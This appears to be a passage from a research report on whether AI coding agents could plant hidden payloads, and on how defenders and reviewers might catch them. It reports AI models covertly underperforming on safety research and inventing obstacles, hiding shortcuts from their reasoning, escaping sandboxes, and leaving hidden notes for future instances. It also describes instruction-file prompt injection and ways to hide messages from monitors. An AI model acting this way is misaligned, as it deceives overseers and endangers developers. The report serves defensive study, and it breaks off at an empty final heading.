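Attackers have started to use project files and instruction files against real developers. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The text looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained instructions for the coding agent to install a malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, noticed the file because its software blocked the installation. No code from the package ran, and nobody knows how the file got there.

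Forever Security suspects that a website put the AGENTS.md file on its customer's machine. An agent started in the Downloads folder will read any AGENTS.md it finds there, and a web page can save a file to that folder without a click and choose its name. The company built a page that did this, but that doesn't show that the real attacker used the same route. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) separates the discovery from the tests that followed. Forever Security says the file from the customer's machine worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the company ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. For Claude Code, it wrote a different file, which leaked a login token in about half of the tests.

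Forever Security also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. David could not check the company's figures, and a company that sells protection benefits if the problem looks common. The blocked installation is better evidence than the percentages, because it shows that somebody wrote such a file for use and that an agent began to follow its instructions.

The instructions in AGENTS.md also directed Codex to change its own machine-wide settings file, so that the attacker's addition would load in later sessions in any folder. Deleting AGENTS.md would not have undone that change. The attack thus created a second payload in the agent's configuration, although the instructions did not direct the agent to hide anything in a software project.

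Other attackers have planted configuration that tools run automatically. Google Cloud describes a project file that makes a code editor download and run an attacker's program when the user opens the project folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google Cloud's security division, verified that the file was malicious, and Google's threat intelligence service linked it to a group it tracks.

In June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma hit Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. According to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, attackers used a contributor's account to push a commit with configuration files that would run code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or an editor. Some hours later, an automated GitHub sweep disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the tools that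 ran the code. It also reports that earlier in the week the attackers had stolen publishing credentials and released malicious packages with valid SLSA signatures.

In the Google and Miasma cases, the attackers wrote the payload themselves and the coding tool's settings made it run the payload, so the attacks didn't depend on a model misjudging anything. Pillar's and NVIDIA's experiments showed that outside text can also make an agent write unwanted code into a project, and that the agent may then describe its work as if nothing unusual had happened. None of the attacks described here made an agent do this in a real project. Such an attack is still plausible, since it would combine a method that works in demonstrations with access that attackers already have.

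### The model's own initiative

A model could also hide a payload even if nobody had poisoned it or planted instructions for it. It would need to pursue a goal its users had not given it and conceal what it was doing. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give a model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does.

The test result closest to a hidden payload appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the model's abilities and risks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of the model, saved before training was complete. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, either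 publicly or internally.

Apollo's tests used artificial situations in which deception would help the model reach a goal, and according to the system card, the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic traced the behaviour at least partly to a known fault in the snapshot, which followed harmful instructions from its operators too readily. Further training largely corrected this before release. The result shows that a model can try to leave hidden notes without anyone describing the technique to it, but it's poor evidence of how often a finished model would do so during ordinary work.

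### What developers reported in 2026

In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says that a model might contribute to a catastrophe by inserting a backdoor into code to help later models that do not share their developers' aims. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low but not negligible, because it did not believe that the model had coherent dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the tests. This argument depends on the tests, so it is weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested.

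In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. One test placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This test measured whether models respected restrictions, not whether they hid payloads in code. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that, in one test, a pre-release version considered the possibility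 that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The document also describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model's written reasoning could supply evidence of intent that finished code lacks, but reasoning that mentions no misconduct is weak evidence of good conduct if training has discouraged the model from mentioning it.

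These findings are only partly reassuring. They come from the companies that sell the models, and testing whether a model interferes with a monitor or escapes a sandbox doesn't measure how often it would slip a subtle flaw into an ordinary pull request. Such flaws would also be hard to count because they can look like honest mistakes.

### Covert underperformance

OpenAI found a related problem in both real work and tests. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described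 as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

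This is relevant to hidden payloads because nobody told the model to do poor work, its output did not disclose this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. It shows that a leading model's coding work can depart from what its users want in ways they don't easily notice. These results weaken the argument that such behaviour occurs only in contrived tests.

The model withheld effort, which left out something the project should have had. A hidden payload is something added without reviewers' approval, and OpenAI did not report that the model had put anything into the files that would act later or carry a message, so this is still not a case of one. Withheld effort and payloads also need different methods of detection. OpenAI found the gap by comparing results over many matched tasks, and no single poor answer would have revealed it. A payload is in one particular file, where a reviewer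 at least has a chance of finding it.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a deployed model planting a concealed payload in a software project unprompted. *Dead Drops in Public*, an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, describes artifacts that an AI agent left in public repositories during a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A dead drop is a place where a spy leaves something for another person to collect, much like the file that Lampson's untrustworthy program could leave for its owner. The agent may have been following an attacker's orders, so the artifacts alone do not show that it acted unprompted.

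Even if investigators clearly identified hidden code in an agent's work, they would not know at first how it got there. They would have to rule out an honest mistake, a poisoned model and planted text before concluding that the model had acted on its own initiative. The session log could reveal planted text if it recorded everything the agent had read, but it would not show a backdoor in the model's weights.

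## Can data hidden in code, comments or configuration be found?

Hidden data that isn't executed, such as a message in a comment or in a list of settings, doesn't affect how a program runs. A defender can search the files for traces of a message or reduce the space available to hide one. Reducing the space works even if the defender doesn't know whether there is a message.

### How much can a file carry?

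When several forms are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry information. A choice among N forms carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a choice among eight forms carries at most three bits. The bits from independent choices add up.

Suppose writing a file involves ten two-way choices. They can be made in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the file can carry at most ten bits, enough to identify one message from an agreed list of 1,024. If a tool enforces project rules that fix eight of the choices, only 2² = 4 versions remain, and the capacity falls to two bits. The defender can reduce the capacity this way without knowing which choices carried a message or how it would have been decoded.

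This figure is an upper bound, and real messages usually carry less. A sender who expects later edits must repeat some of the data so that it survives. Programmers also seldom use the alternatives equally often. If they use one of two forms nine times out of ten, a sender who keeps to that proportion can carry only about 0.47 bits per choice on average. A sender who uses both forms equally often can carry the full bit, but a statistical comparison might reveal the unusual mixture.

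Encoding a 128-bit secret key takes at least 128 binary choices, so a tight limit on the amount of data that can be hidden can stop the key from leaking through a short file. The limit gives less protection against very short messages, because one bit is enough to convey the answer to an important yes-or-no question. The amount that can be hidden also adds up across a project's files and the sessions in which an agent edits them.

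### Invisible and misleading characters

Some ways of hiding data leave unmistakable traces. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, includes invisible characters. Some of them control whether text runs left to right or right to left, which is needed to mix English with Arabic or Hebrew.

In 2021 Boucher and Anderson disclosed an attack called Trojan Source, which uses these direction controls to show reviewers code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. (A compiler translates source code into a program.) *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that most compilers accept the controls inside comments and quoted text. According to Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains*, the disclosure forced GitHub and other platforms to respond. GitHub now shows a warning on files that contain direction controls, and the GCC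 and Rust compilers check for them.

Attackers continued to use deceptive characters after these warnings. In October 2025, Koi Security discovered GlassWorm, a self-spreading program in extensions for the code editor VS Code. It used invisible characters to hide malicious code from reviewers and security tools, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. The attackers compromised seven extensions on the Open VSX marketplace on 17 October, and iTnews counted more than 10,700 downloads. Endor Labs puts the campaign's total at more than 35,000.

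Koi's first clue was odd behaviour, as in the xz case. heise's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions* reports that an extension called CodeJoy was using the network in ways unrelated to its purpose. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) reported in November that GlassWorm had returned in three more extensions, with over 10,000 downloads. Boychenko's *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (October 2026) described two malicious editor themes in a cluster linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

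Invisible characters hid code meant to run in GlassWorm, but they can also hide text meant for an AI to read, as in Pillar Security's attack on rule files. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) examined 8,308 outputs from five language models that had received instructions in such characters. The models followed the instructions far more often when they had tools, as coding agents normally do.

A program that flags every character not on a whitelist, or list of permitted characters, would have found the hidden characters in GlassWorm before anyone ran it. The test is exact because the program only checks whether each character is on the list and doesn't have to interpret the hidden text. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, ran a scanner for suspicious characters on AI-written English texts. It flagged all 160 texts with invisible characters and none of the 160 without.

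A list of forbidden characters is less reliable, because whoever writes it must think of every dangerous one. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. A ban on these two categories would still miss the invisible characters in others.

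Whitelists can cause false alarms in projects that contain translations, names from many languages or emoji, some of which need invisible characters to display properly. Such a project could apply the strict list only to code and settings. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends banning invisible characters in high-risk places unless they are written as visible codes. It also recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned version and raising an alert if the cleaning removed anything. The characters GlassWorm used are not hard to find, but it spread because nobody ran an effective check like this before people installed the extensions.

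### Strings that look random

Encrypted or compressed data is visible but unreadable. Scanners built to find leaked passwords and keys can also find hidden data, because they often search for this kind of text. Some match the known format of a particular company's keys. Others estimate entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters are. In a string made from 16 different symbols, entropy reaches its maximum of 4 bits per character when all 16 are equally common. Encrypted and well-compressed data come close to the maximum for the set of symbols they use, while ordinary words and code are more repetitive and so have lower entropy.

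Measuring entropy works poorly on short strings. A string of 16 characters can't score above 4 bits per character however random it is, and ordinary English scores about 4 if the scanner counts only how often each letter occurs. A threshold low enough to catch short secrets will therefore also flag harmless text.

Long strings also cause false alarms because software projects contain a lot of legitimate random-looking data. Cryptographic keys must be unpredictable to be secure. Hashes, such as the checksums Git computes for each file, look random by design, and a project may store thousands of them to verify the packages it uses. Test files can contain compressed or deliberately damaged data, as those in xz did. If an attacker replaced a 256-bit hash with 256 bits of well-encrypted message, no statistical test could distinguish the two.

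Developers usually silence such alarms by exempting the files that cause them, but data can then be hidden in those files without setting off an alarm. A better test is whether somebody can reproduce the data. A reviewer can recompute a hash from the file it supposedly describes, and a project can require a readable script that generates each test file. This wouldn't work for every file, since no script generated the damaged sample in a user's bug report, but it would reduce the number of opaque files that reviewers have to accept on trust.

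### Watermarks show how much ordinary code can carry

A message can also be spread over ordinary choices, such as which of two equivalent expressions a programmer writes. Every character is then on the whitelist, and no string looks random. Nobody can measure how often attackers do this successfully, but researchers who watermark code use a similar technique to place an identifier in AI-written code, so that the model's developer can later prove where the code came from.

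In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) put a 24-bit identifier into 1,750 Python files, 500 of them written by AI models. They encoded it in the naming style of variables and in eight kinds of choice between equivalent pieces of code. Their detector recovered the identifier from every watermarked file that had not been changed afterwards, and reported none in the same files without a watermark. Twenty-four bits allow almost 17 million different identifiers. According to Choi and colleagues, earlier watermarks that also work on finished code carried at most 4 bits, which allow 16 identifiers.

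Files in the shortest group averaged 42 lines, with room for about 35 bits, and the GPT-4.1 files averaged 109 lines, with room for 92 bits. Capacity ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 bits per line across all the groups. At that rate, a 128-bit key would need very roughly 150 to 300 lines, with no room for error correction. These figures may be too high for code in general, because Choi and colleagues left out human-written files with room for fewer than 32 bits.

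They then altered the watermarked files to see how much of the identifier survived. The table shows the share of files from which the detector still recovered all 24 bits, with the same level of error correction in both groups.

| Change to the file | Shortest files (about 42 lines) | Longest files (about 463 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Four variables renamed | 98.4% | 100% |
| Eight variables renamed | 1.6% | 99.6% |
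| 10% of all choices flipped at random | 9.8% | 94.1% |
| Every choice about the order of terms overwritten | 41.6% | 81.6% |

The identifier survived more often in the longest files because each of its bits could be repeated in several places. When Choi and colleagues used stronger error correction on files of about 94 lines, the identifier survived the renaming of eight variables in 97.6% of them. Casual editing may likewise destroy a hidden message in a short file but leave a short message in a long file intact.

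Asking another AI model to rewrite the code has less predictable effects. Choi and colleagues prove that their watermark cannot survive a rewrite based only on what the program does. But a model that receives the old code may copy many of its details. *SWaRL* (2026) had two models refactor watermarked code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. It measured detection with a score that is 1 if the detector always ranks marked code above unmarked code and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Earlier watermarks became much harder to detect, but on one set of programming tasks SWaRL's own still scored 0.819 after one model's rewrite and 0.884 after the other's.

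In other studies too, how well a watermark survived changes to the code depended on the scheme. When *CLASP* (2025) renamed up to all of a program's variables, its watermark remained much more stable than two earlier ones. It could also still be recovered after GPT-4o rewrote the code to remove it. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) found that obfuscation, which makes code less readable without changing its behaviour, breaks a common family of watermarks. But obfuscation is of little use to developers who need to read their code.

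These experiments measure how well someone with the secret key can recover a message, not whether a reviewer without the key would notice it. Running the program wouldn't help the reviewer much. In *MATRIX*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their watermark broke the code in at most 0.14% of cases, and they detected it with 99.2% average accuracy. They also criticise earlier watermarks for leaving fixed patterns that an observer could discover by comparing many marked samples. A defender with one suspicious file and no clean version of it has much less to compare.

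Watermarks also don't have to look natural. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a variable is named in a style that Python programmers seldom use for variables, and a comparison is written back to front. A reviewer might well ask for changes to both. An attacker who wanted to avoid questions would have to give up such choices, which would reduce the amount of data the code could hide.

### What formatting and comment removal take away

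An automatic formatter rewrites code in a standard layout. Where that layout allows only one arrangement of spaces, blank lines and line breaks, they can't carry hidden data. Sorting can also remove hidden data. Ten lines whose order doesn't matter can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so their order can carry almost 22 bits, but it carries none if a tool always sorts them alphabetically. The same is true of many lists in configuration files. Standard layout also helps against code that misleads by its appearance, as Wheeler noted in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010).

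Removing comments from code eliminates any data hidden in them, including text addressed to a later AI session. It also removes explanations that developers rely on, so few projects would want to do it everywhere. Instruction files can't be cleaned this way because they consist entirely of prose.

Reformatting code and deleting its comments do not remove data hidden in the code itself. Choi and colleagues prove that changing spacing, comments, blank lines and the order of imports (lines that load other code) removes none of their watermark, because the detector reads the program's structure and ignores its layout.

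Rules about names and expressions leave less room for hidden data. In the shortest files, naming style provided about 24 of the 35 bits of capacity. Enforcing one naming style would leave about 11 bits, too few for the 24-bit identifier. This applies the abstract example on a larger scale, and nobody has to suspect a particular file. But developers would still choose the words in names, the wording of comments and how to divide a task into functions, and no formatter can standardise these choices without doing the programmer's work.

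The formatter should run before the commit, because the repository's history would otherwise keep the unformatted version.

### Can language models hide messages?

Watermarking programs follow a fixed procedure that researchers designed. A coding agent might have to hide data without such a procedure. Most tests of this ability use prose instead of code.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asked three small commercial models to answer everyday questions while hiding a phrase of up to 20 characters. Each model received an encoding rule, and a fresh copy of the same model then tried to recover the phrase using that rule. The copies succeeded for 4,821 of 7,200 answers, or 67%. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 89% of its phrases, Claude-Haiku-4.5 59% and GPT-5.4-mini 53%.

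Many of these messages were poorly hidden. When the rule was one of two standard text encodings, GPT-5.4-mini left the encoded string itself in 652 of 800 answers, where a scanner for random-looking strings would have a good chance of finding it. Some of the recoveries may have been partly guesswork. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, perhaps correcting what looked like a spelling mistake.

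Other messages were hard to find even for researchers who knew the wording. Tailor and colleagues wrote programs to search each answer for its phrase. After reading the answers, they added searches for patterns that the instructions had not specified, and found phrases in another 706 answers, almost all from Gemini. Even then, 946 of the successful recoveries remained unexplained. A search program finds only the patterns its programmers thought of, and a defender would also not know the message.

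The researchers also gave the answers to an AI monitor, which saw only the question and the answer and rated how suspicious the answer looked. The monitor's success depended heavily on how the message was hidden. In a wider test of 48 combinations of model and encoding rule, answers with hidden messages tended to look less suspicious than clean ones in eight combinations. In one of the eight, Gemini delivered all 400 of its messages, each only four bits long. Those answers scored an average of 0.47 out of 10 for suspicion, compared with 2.47 for clean answers. The clean answers were not matched question by question, so the gap may partly reflect easier questions, but the monitor evidently saw no sign of the hidden messages.

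These models were told to hide a message and given a rule for doing so, so the results show their ability rather than their inclination. The leading models may be more capable than the small ones tested. Dimgba and Williams cite two studies that gave models more freedom. In 2025 Mathew and colleagues used reinforcement learning to develop hidden communication between models, and neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented it. In 2026 Rippin and colleagues showed that agents with tools can build sophisticated systems for hiding messages. Coding agents have such tools because their job is to write and run programs.

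### Detecting a message that leaves no mark

Dimgba and Williams tested several hiding methods against one detector, which they set to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean texts. The detector caught all 104 messages hidden in invisible characters, 51 of 104 when the message influenced nearly every word of the text, and 1 of 104 when the message was spread over a few choices between synonyms. It also flagged 1 of 104 clean texts, so it did no better than chance on the synonym method.

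The synonym messages were only one to four bits long. So few altered words give a detector very little evidence, and an honest writer might have chosen each of them. If a sender can match the normal frequency of every choice exactly, a detector that sees only the text has no statistical difference to find. Few practical methods are likely to achieve this, but shorter messages leave a smaller difference.

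Making the detector more sensitive helped the defence destroy 72 of the 104 synonym messages, but the defence also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean texts. In a project with few real payloads, almost all of the rewritten texts would have contained no hidden message.

Rewriting every text without trying to detect anything worked much better. After a small language model rephrased the texts, only 1 of the 104 synonym messages survived intact. But these messages were fragile, and some of the code watermarks survived rewriting by larger models. Rewriting is also riskier for code than for prose, because a slight change in meaning can introduce a bug. A project that rewrote every change would have to test and review the new version and trust the model that wrote it.

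## How well do human reviewers catch deliberate concealment?

Formatters and lists of permitted characters can't judge what a program does, so projects usually rely on human reviewers to keep out latent backdoors. Few published experiments have tested how well people find deliberately hidden defects. In most studies of security review, researchers instead plant ordinary flaws without disguising them, and reviewers still miss many of them.

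### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation describes a test in which Yee and a colleague, David Wagner, added a bug to Pvote and asked security experts to find it. Pvote, a voting-machine program of only 460 lines, was meant to be as secure and as easy to verify as possible. Wagner's later account of the test conditions accompanied a puzzle that let the public try the same task, and Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces that account.

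The reviewers had a great deal of help. They knew that at least one bug was in a marked region of about 100 lines. They had Pvote's design principles and a detailed argument for why the original program was secure, and they could question its authors. The exercise imitated an attack by an insider, so Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to treat the two of them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, however, they promised truthful answers to factual questions whose answers the reviewers could have checked themselves, such as how the Python language works.

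Yee and Wagner chose a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some votes for every candidate and check the totals. The reviewers therefore had to find it by studying the code.

Wagner leaves out the reviewers' results, which appear in the dissertation, and asks readers to try the puzzle before looking anything up. The conditions are still a useful standard of comparison, since hardly any everyday review gives reviewers so much help. But they also restricted the attackers, who had to fit one bug into a clean program not designed to hide anything. A coding agent that writes a whole feature has more freedom because it also writes the code around the payload.

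### Hack-a-Vote

Hack-a-Vote, an exercise in a security course at Rice University, gives a rough catch rate for deliberately hidden flaws. In a run reported in 2004, pairs of graduate students played corrupt developers and spent two weeks hiding flaws in a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines. Some flaws changed the votes or let people vote without authorisation, while others revealed how people had voted or disabled the machines. Some pairs kept their changes inactive under the conditions a tester was likely to create.

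Each pair then had a week to audit the programs of two other pairs. The auditors knew the original program, but the rules forbade comparing the files directly, so they had to rely on memory.

Two pairs of reviewers audited each program. About two-thirds of the hidden flaws were found by both pairs. Only one pair found each of the others, except for one flaw that both missed. A typical pair therefore seems to have caught about four in five. The second audit caught nearly everything the first had missed, which is a good reason to have more than one reviewer.

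In one program, the auditors found the hidden flaw suspicious but didn't work out that it could remove a candidate from the final count, although a mistake in the flaw itself may have confused them. In an everyday review, someone who noticed the same lines might have dismissed them as clumsy programming and approved them.

The course continued for years with similar results. Dan Wallach, who taught the course, said in *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a news report from the university, that students "often, but not always" found the changes. He saw little reason to believe that official testing of real voting machines would do as well, because their software is much larger and more complex.

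The auditors had other advantages too. They knew that every program contained something malicious, the code was clean and well commented, and the rules prevented the attackers from rewriting large parts of the program. On the other hand, both the auditors and the attackers were students, and the auditors had other work to do. The exercise provides no false alarm rate.

Nobody knows how quickly the catch rate falls as programs grow. One commercial voting machine of the time ran on more than 50,000 lines of code, 25 times as many as the classroom program. An employee of a company that had reviewed the machine thought a hidden change would have a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed, but that figure had not been measured.

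### How often do reviewers miss ordinary flaws?

Experiments with ordinary flaws have involved many more people. In one, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they reported a problem.

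Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether reviewers find a well-known kind of flaw more easily than a less familiar one. They asked 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security.

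One version of the change contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. This is a standard textbook example, and 52 of the 80 people who received this version found the flaw (65%). The other version let employees buy extra days of holiday but did not reject negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money. Only 14 of 66 people found this flaw (21%).

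Both flaws come from failing to check user input, and neither takes advanced expertise to fix. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to test effort. 76 of the 146 people found it, at about the same rate in both groups, so differences in effort can't explain the gap. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising a dangerous pattern they have seen before than at working out what could go wrong. This makes deliberate concealment harder to detect, since a saboteur can avoid the familiar patterns.

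### What changes when reviewers look for security problems?

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the volunteers that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 60 still did not find it. Anyone who believed they had already found it could skip the second review, so some of the 60 may not have looked again. Still, knowing that a flaw exists doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find it, even in a 140-line change.

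A later experiment measured the effect of the instructions more directly. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 volunteers to four groups and gave them all the same 160-line change. The change had two vulnerabilities. It wrote private data to an error log and protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these also received a checklist.

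| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the exposed data | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists added no statistically significant improvement, even though each included items that pointed to the two flaws. Braz and colleagues say that reviewers who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The share of reviewers who found the outdated algorithm roughly tripled. The share who found the exposed data rose about fifteenfold, but only one reviewer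 had found it without the instruction.

The reviewers' own explanations fit these results. Nine of those who received no instruction said they missed the exposed data because they were concentrating on something other than security. An instruction can fix that, but it can't supply missing knowledge, which was the most common reason instructed reviewers gave for missing the outdated algorithm. Two professional security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

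Everyday review may be closer to the first row of the table. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned potential security flaws, though this could also mean that few changes contained such flaws. They also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if each reviewer misses a lot.

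### A poisoned assistant

The studies so far used code written by people. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first experiments with a deliberately corrupted AI tool. The researchers watched 30 professional developers, 12 of them security specialists, complete three short programming tasks. They had poisoned a small language model to suggest insecure code for these tasks, and did not tell the developers. Ten developers used the model to generate whole pieces of code from a written description, ten used it to complete code as they typed, and ten worked without it.

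The researchers judged the encryption task on the choice of key and encryption mode. The table shows the share of developers in each group whose finished code was insecure.

| Part of the work | Tool that generated code | Tool that completed code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command | 70% | 50% | 20% |

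Almost all the insecure code in the first group came directly from the poisoned suggestions. Developers typically typed a simple request and skimmed the answer. They later said in interviews that they had mainly checked its logic. All four security specialists in this group accepted at least one poisoned suggestion.

The completion tool did less damage, partly because developers who used it often started with code from the internet, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete piece. Developers were most vulnerable when something went wrong. One security specialist had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's insecure alternative while trying to fix an unrelated error.

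In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote an insecure query, so the poisoned suggestions can't have raised the rate much. With ten people in each group, small differences between groups could be due to chance.

The developers in this experiment were also writing code rather than reviewing someone else's change. Oh and colleagues came closer to testing review in a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students. They showed respondents two short pieces of vulnerable code and asked which lines were at fault. About 41% correctly identified the fault in one piece and 18% in the other, but only 8% identified both.

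The model was small and weak by today's standards, and developers now hand much longer tasks to coding agents. In 2023, a developer had to choose each suggestion and fit it into the program, whereas a reviewer can now approve an agent's finished pull request without having worked on any of it.

### Is plausible code harder to review?

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI removes a test of whether programmers understand the code. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI will usually fail unless they understand it. A reviewer who receives an AI-written change that already passes its automatic checks faces no similar test, and may feel sure of understanding the change but be wrong. Spinellis supports this with psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers and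 photocopiers.

According to Spinellis, people make many kinds of mistake, including slips, misapplied rules and errors caused by overload, which a reviewer who thinks differently may notice. But a language model produces probable text, so its code tends to look right even when faulty. Spinellis adds that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little, makes people accept bad suggestions and overlook problems the system has missed.

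Spinellis draws on general psychology and gives no measurements of code review. The poisoned-assistant experiment offers some support, since developers who took part skimmed plausible code and used it. But it didn't compare the same code from an AI and from a human colleague, so we can't tell whether they trusted the AI or were just in a hurry. Some of the developers with the completion tool copied code from web pages, which can be just as careless.

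Spinellis's suggestion that junior programmers are more at risk has less support. Experience did not reliably improve accuracy in the 2013 experiment. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional software development did not significantly predict whether a reviewer found either flaw. Specialist knowledge may help more than years of work, although it did not protect the four specialists who used the code generator.

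Plausibility probably does make flaws harder to find, but people write plausible code too. Most uninstructed reviewers in the 2022 experiment missed flaws that people had written, and underhanded code is plausible by definition. AI may therefore make honest mistakes look more convincing without making sabotage much harder to spot than a skilled human saboteur could. Researchers could test the effect of trust by giving reviewers the same mix of flawed and harmless changes, randomly telling them that a person or an AI wrote each one, and checking whether they catch fewer flaws in the changes attributed to AI. Measuring the effect of plausibility would require flaws that people and AI models had actually produced.

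### What happens when reviewers can't keep up?

Even skilled reviewers can't catch anything in a change they aren't asked to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

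The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, both before and after. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

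These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. If the volume and the percentages are measured from about the same period, those 100 became 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment rose more slowly than the total, from about 39 to 65.

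The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved other pull requests more quickly. However, an approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since a good change may need no correction.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The company attached the labels itself, and AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the thinner review at this company looks more like a result of volume than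 of special trust in AI.

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up repairs did not clearly increase. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, although He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects. It is hardly reassuring about hidden payloads, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and they would not notice a successful payload.

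### From experiments to busy teams

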